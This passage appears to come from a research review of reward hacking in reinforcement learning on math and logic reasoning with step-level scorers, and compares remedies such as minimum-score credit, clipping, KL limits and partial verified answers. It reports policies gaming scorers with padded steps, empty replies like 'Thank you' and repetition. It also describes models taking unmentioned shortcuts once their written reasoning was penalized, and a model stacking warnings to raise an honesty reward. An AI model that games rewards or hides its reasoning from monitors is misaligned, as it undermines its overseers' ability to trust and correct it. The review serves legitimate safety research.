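With the sum, the plan gets 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, although the solution is wrong. If the policy adds three more planning steps at the start, each scoring 0.9, the credit for the first step rises to 3.5. With the minimum, that credit stays at −0.6 however many planning steps the policy adds. Steps after the worst one get no credit, because they can't change the minimum.

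PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the invalid step in this example gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. The model had learned to describe its thinking without solving the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

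But every run that relied only on the scorer eventually failed, the main example at about step 270. The policy began to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. As in the AIME run with Qwen's scorer, taking the minimum step score encourages this. A correct solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.6, while a single harmless remark that scores 0.9 gets 0.9. The paper also attributes the failure to the scorer rating each step without seeing what comes next, so it cannot detect that "Thank you" is the whole answer. A validity scorer that reads the complete argument before rating it could avoid this mistake.

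Another failure came from the baseline, the amount training subtracts from an answer's score to compare it with other answers to the same problem. One version penalized solutions with more steps even when their overall scores were equal, so the policy learned to put everything into a single very long step. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

### Adding some verified answers

The researchers then added a reward for matching the known answer on 800 of the policy's 8,000 training problems. The other 7,200 still used only the step scores. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests.

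| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Known answers to all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, plus known answers to 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture did best with all three models, and in the run the paper plots, it prevented the late collapse. The advantage in accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of it comes from one set of 40 problems, on which the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, its lead is less than a point. On those same four tests, the other two models show a lead of about 2.5 points over step scores alone. All these figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't include the damage from later failures.

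Verified answers also did not prevent collapse at every setting. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. A few long, repetitive answers had ended with the right result and earned the full reward, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself.

A validity scorer could use the same mixture in the closed setting, with a solver checking a tenth of the policy's arguments. Another way to use a small number of exact checks is to correct the policy with audits, as Moya and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have tested whether checking closed logic problems would also stop a policy from exploiting the scorer on open arguments, which the solver can't check.

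### Earlier limits on step rewards

PURE followed earlier attempts to stop a policy from collecting rewards for extra steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus a score for each step. Accuracy on the MATH test fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data, whereas training with the reward for correct answers alone raised it to 30.6%. The policy had filled its solutions with short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Each of these steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but every one added to the total, which reached about 146 for one solution.

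Their first remedy, clipping, replaces each step score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. If η is 0.7, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0, −0.3 and 0. A useless step that scores 0.15 gets a reward of −0.55 instead of 0.15. Their second remedy, delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 come before the final one, the rewards are 0.5, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps after the first would not change the total.

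Clipping and delta together raised accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. They clearly prevented the damage, but the scorer added little. Gao and colleagues also weighted the reward for correct answers five times as heavily as a step score. With clipping but without that reward, the highest possible total would be zero, which a policy could get by writing only harmless remarks.

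These methods limit how much reward a policy can gain by adding steps, but the policy can still raise the score of each step by changing its style. If a scorer gives an invalid inference 0.1 in plain prose and 0.7 in template form, the minimum of the scores still rises when the policy adopts the template.

### KL limits and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the hard problem from the four-answer example, strengthening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.5 reduces template answers from 82% to 44%, but also reduces valid answers from 2.6% to 1.7%.

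The penalty works better when rewards have a fixed range. If scores run from 0 to 1, the odds of one answer against another can grow at most 148-fold at β = 0.2. If step scores can add up without limit, the pressure can also grow without limit. Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.1, and accuracy still fell to 11.2%. The PURE runs that collapsed used a much weaker penalty of 0.001.

Early stopping also limits the damage if the developer has a measure that doesn't depend on the scorer. In another run in the 2024 experiments, which used normalized step scores, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five. Stopping early would have avoided most of the loss, although the result would still have been slightly worse than training on correct answers alone. In the PURE run that failed around step 270, the scorer's reward kept rising while the share of correct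 answers dropped sharply, so a developer who watched only the scorer would have seen no reason to stop.

A developer who spots the problem late can return to an earlier version of the policy. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic did this while training its model Mythos Preview. The model had learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. This closely resembles the imitation of valid arguments, since the model produced the outward signs of honesty that the reward favored. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before resuming. Without that change, the model would probably have learned the same habit again.

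Early stopping helps only if the policy improves before it starts to exploit the scorer. On hard problems, the policy may learn the template first, in which case any checkpoint with better reasoning would also use the template.

### Penalizing the template directly

The most obvious remedy is to subtract points for numbered premises, "therefore" and other signs of the template, but this leaves the scorer's bias in place. Suppose the scorer adds 0.2 for any formal-looking list, and the developer subtracts 0.3 for numbered ones. A numbered list now lowers the reward by 0.1, but a lettered list still raises it by 0.2. At β = 0.2, the penalty multiplies the odds of letters over numbers by about 4.5. The developer can penalize letters too, but training can then shift the policy toward headings or "it follows that". Lamparth and colleagues' bias-substitution results show this more generally.

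*Stop Summation* reports a similar result from trying to stop the repetition that had caused the late collapse in its experiments. A detector looked for long identical passages, and repetitive answers got no reward even when the final answer was right. The policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

Training the policy to ignore a cue beforehand may not help either. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models with rewards for following hints in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to wrong answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited the hints without mentioning them in 88% of responses. The figure was 99% when the researchers had first trained the model to resist such hints. Teaching the model to admit when a hint had influenced it lowered the figure to 6%, mostly because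 it then mentioned the hints much more often. In all three cases, the reward for following the hints stayed in place.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the same problem at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

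Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with shortcuts, which fell sharply, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the same period. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

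In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not using its monitors' output as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for finding problems.

A penalty on "therefore" could have a similar effect. The policy would use the word less but keep any other features the scorer overrates, and a developer who counted the word to detect imitation would lose a useful signal. Penalizing numbered premises can also hurt reasoning directly if the numbering helps the model keep track of the premises.

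Instead of penalizing the template, a developer could have a separate language model rewrite each argument in one fixed style and show the scorer only the rewritten version. The policy could then gain nothing from numbered premises. But the rewriter might repair invalid steps, and the policy could learn to write flawed arguments that the rewriter tends to repair, much as it could exploit the translator that prepares arguments for a theorem prover. This approach also seems untested as a training reward for validity.

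### Which remedies have the best support?

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they let a policy keep improving instead of exploiting its scorer.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested in reinforcement learning? | Tested with logical validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks on some answers | Best results for all three PURE models; audits also prevented collapse on the digit task | Yes | Only with provers replacing the scorer |
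| Limits on credit for steps | PURE and clip-and-delta both prevented early collapse | Yes | No |
| Training on the scorer's failures | APRM raised accuracy; REFORM made scorers more robust | Yes, but without a direct measure of exploitation | No |
| General preference data | MuseD's policy made far fewer wrong steps when its scorer also learned from UltraFeedback | Yes, in one comparison | Yes |
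| Varied styles and matched pairs | Rewritten examples nearly removed RuleTaker's errors on rewritten text | No | Yes, for classifiers only |
| KL limits and early stopping | Limit the damage but leave the incentive in place | Yes | Not as a separate test |
| Penalties on template markers | Related penalties led policies to evade detection | Yes, for other behaviours | No |

Researchers seem to have directly compared only one of these remedies, mixing in general preference data, in reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on synthetic logic. But the runs in that comparison differed in more than the scorer's data.

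The remedies would rank differently if the only goal were to reduce imitation of form. Good evidence supports limits on credit, but they mainly prevent padding. Style-crossed data most directly targets a scorer's preference for the template, and it is easy to produce with a generator and a solver. It ranks low because nobody has yet tested whether the improvement lasts once a policy trains against the scorer.
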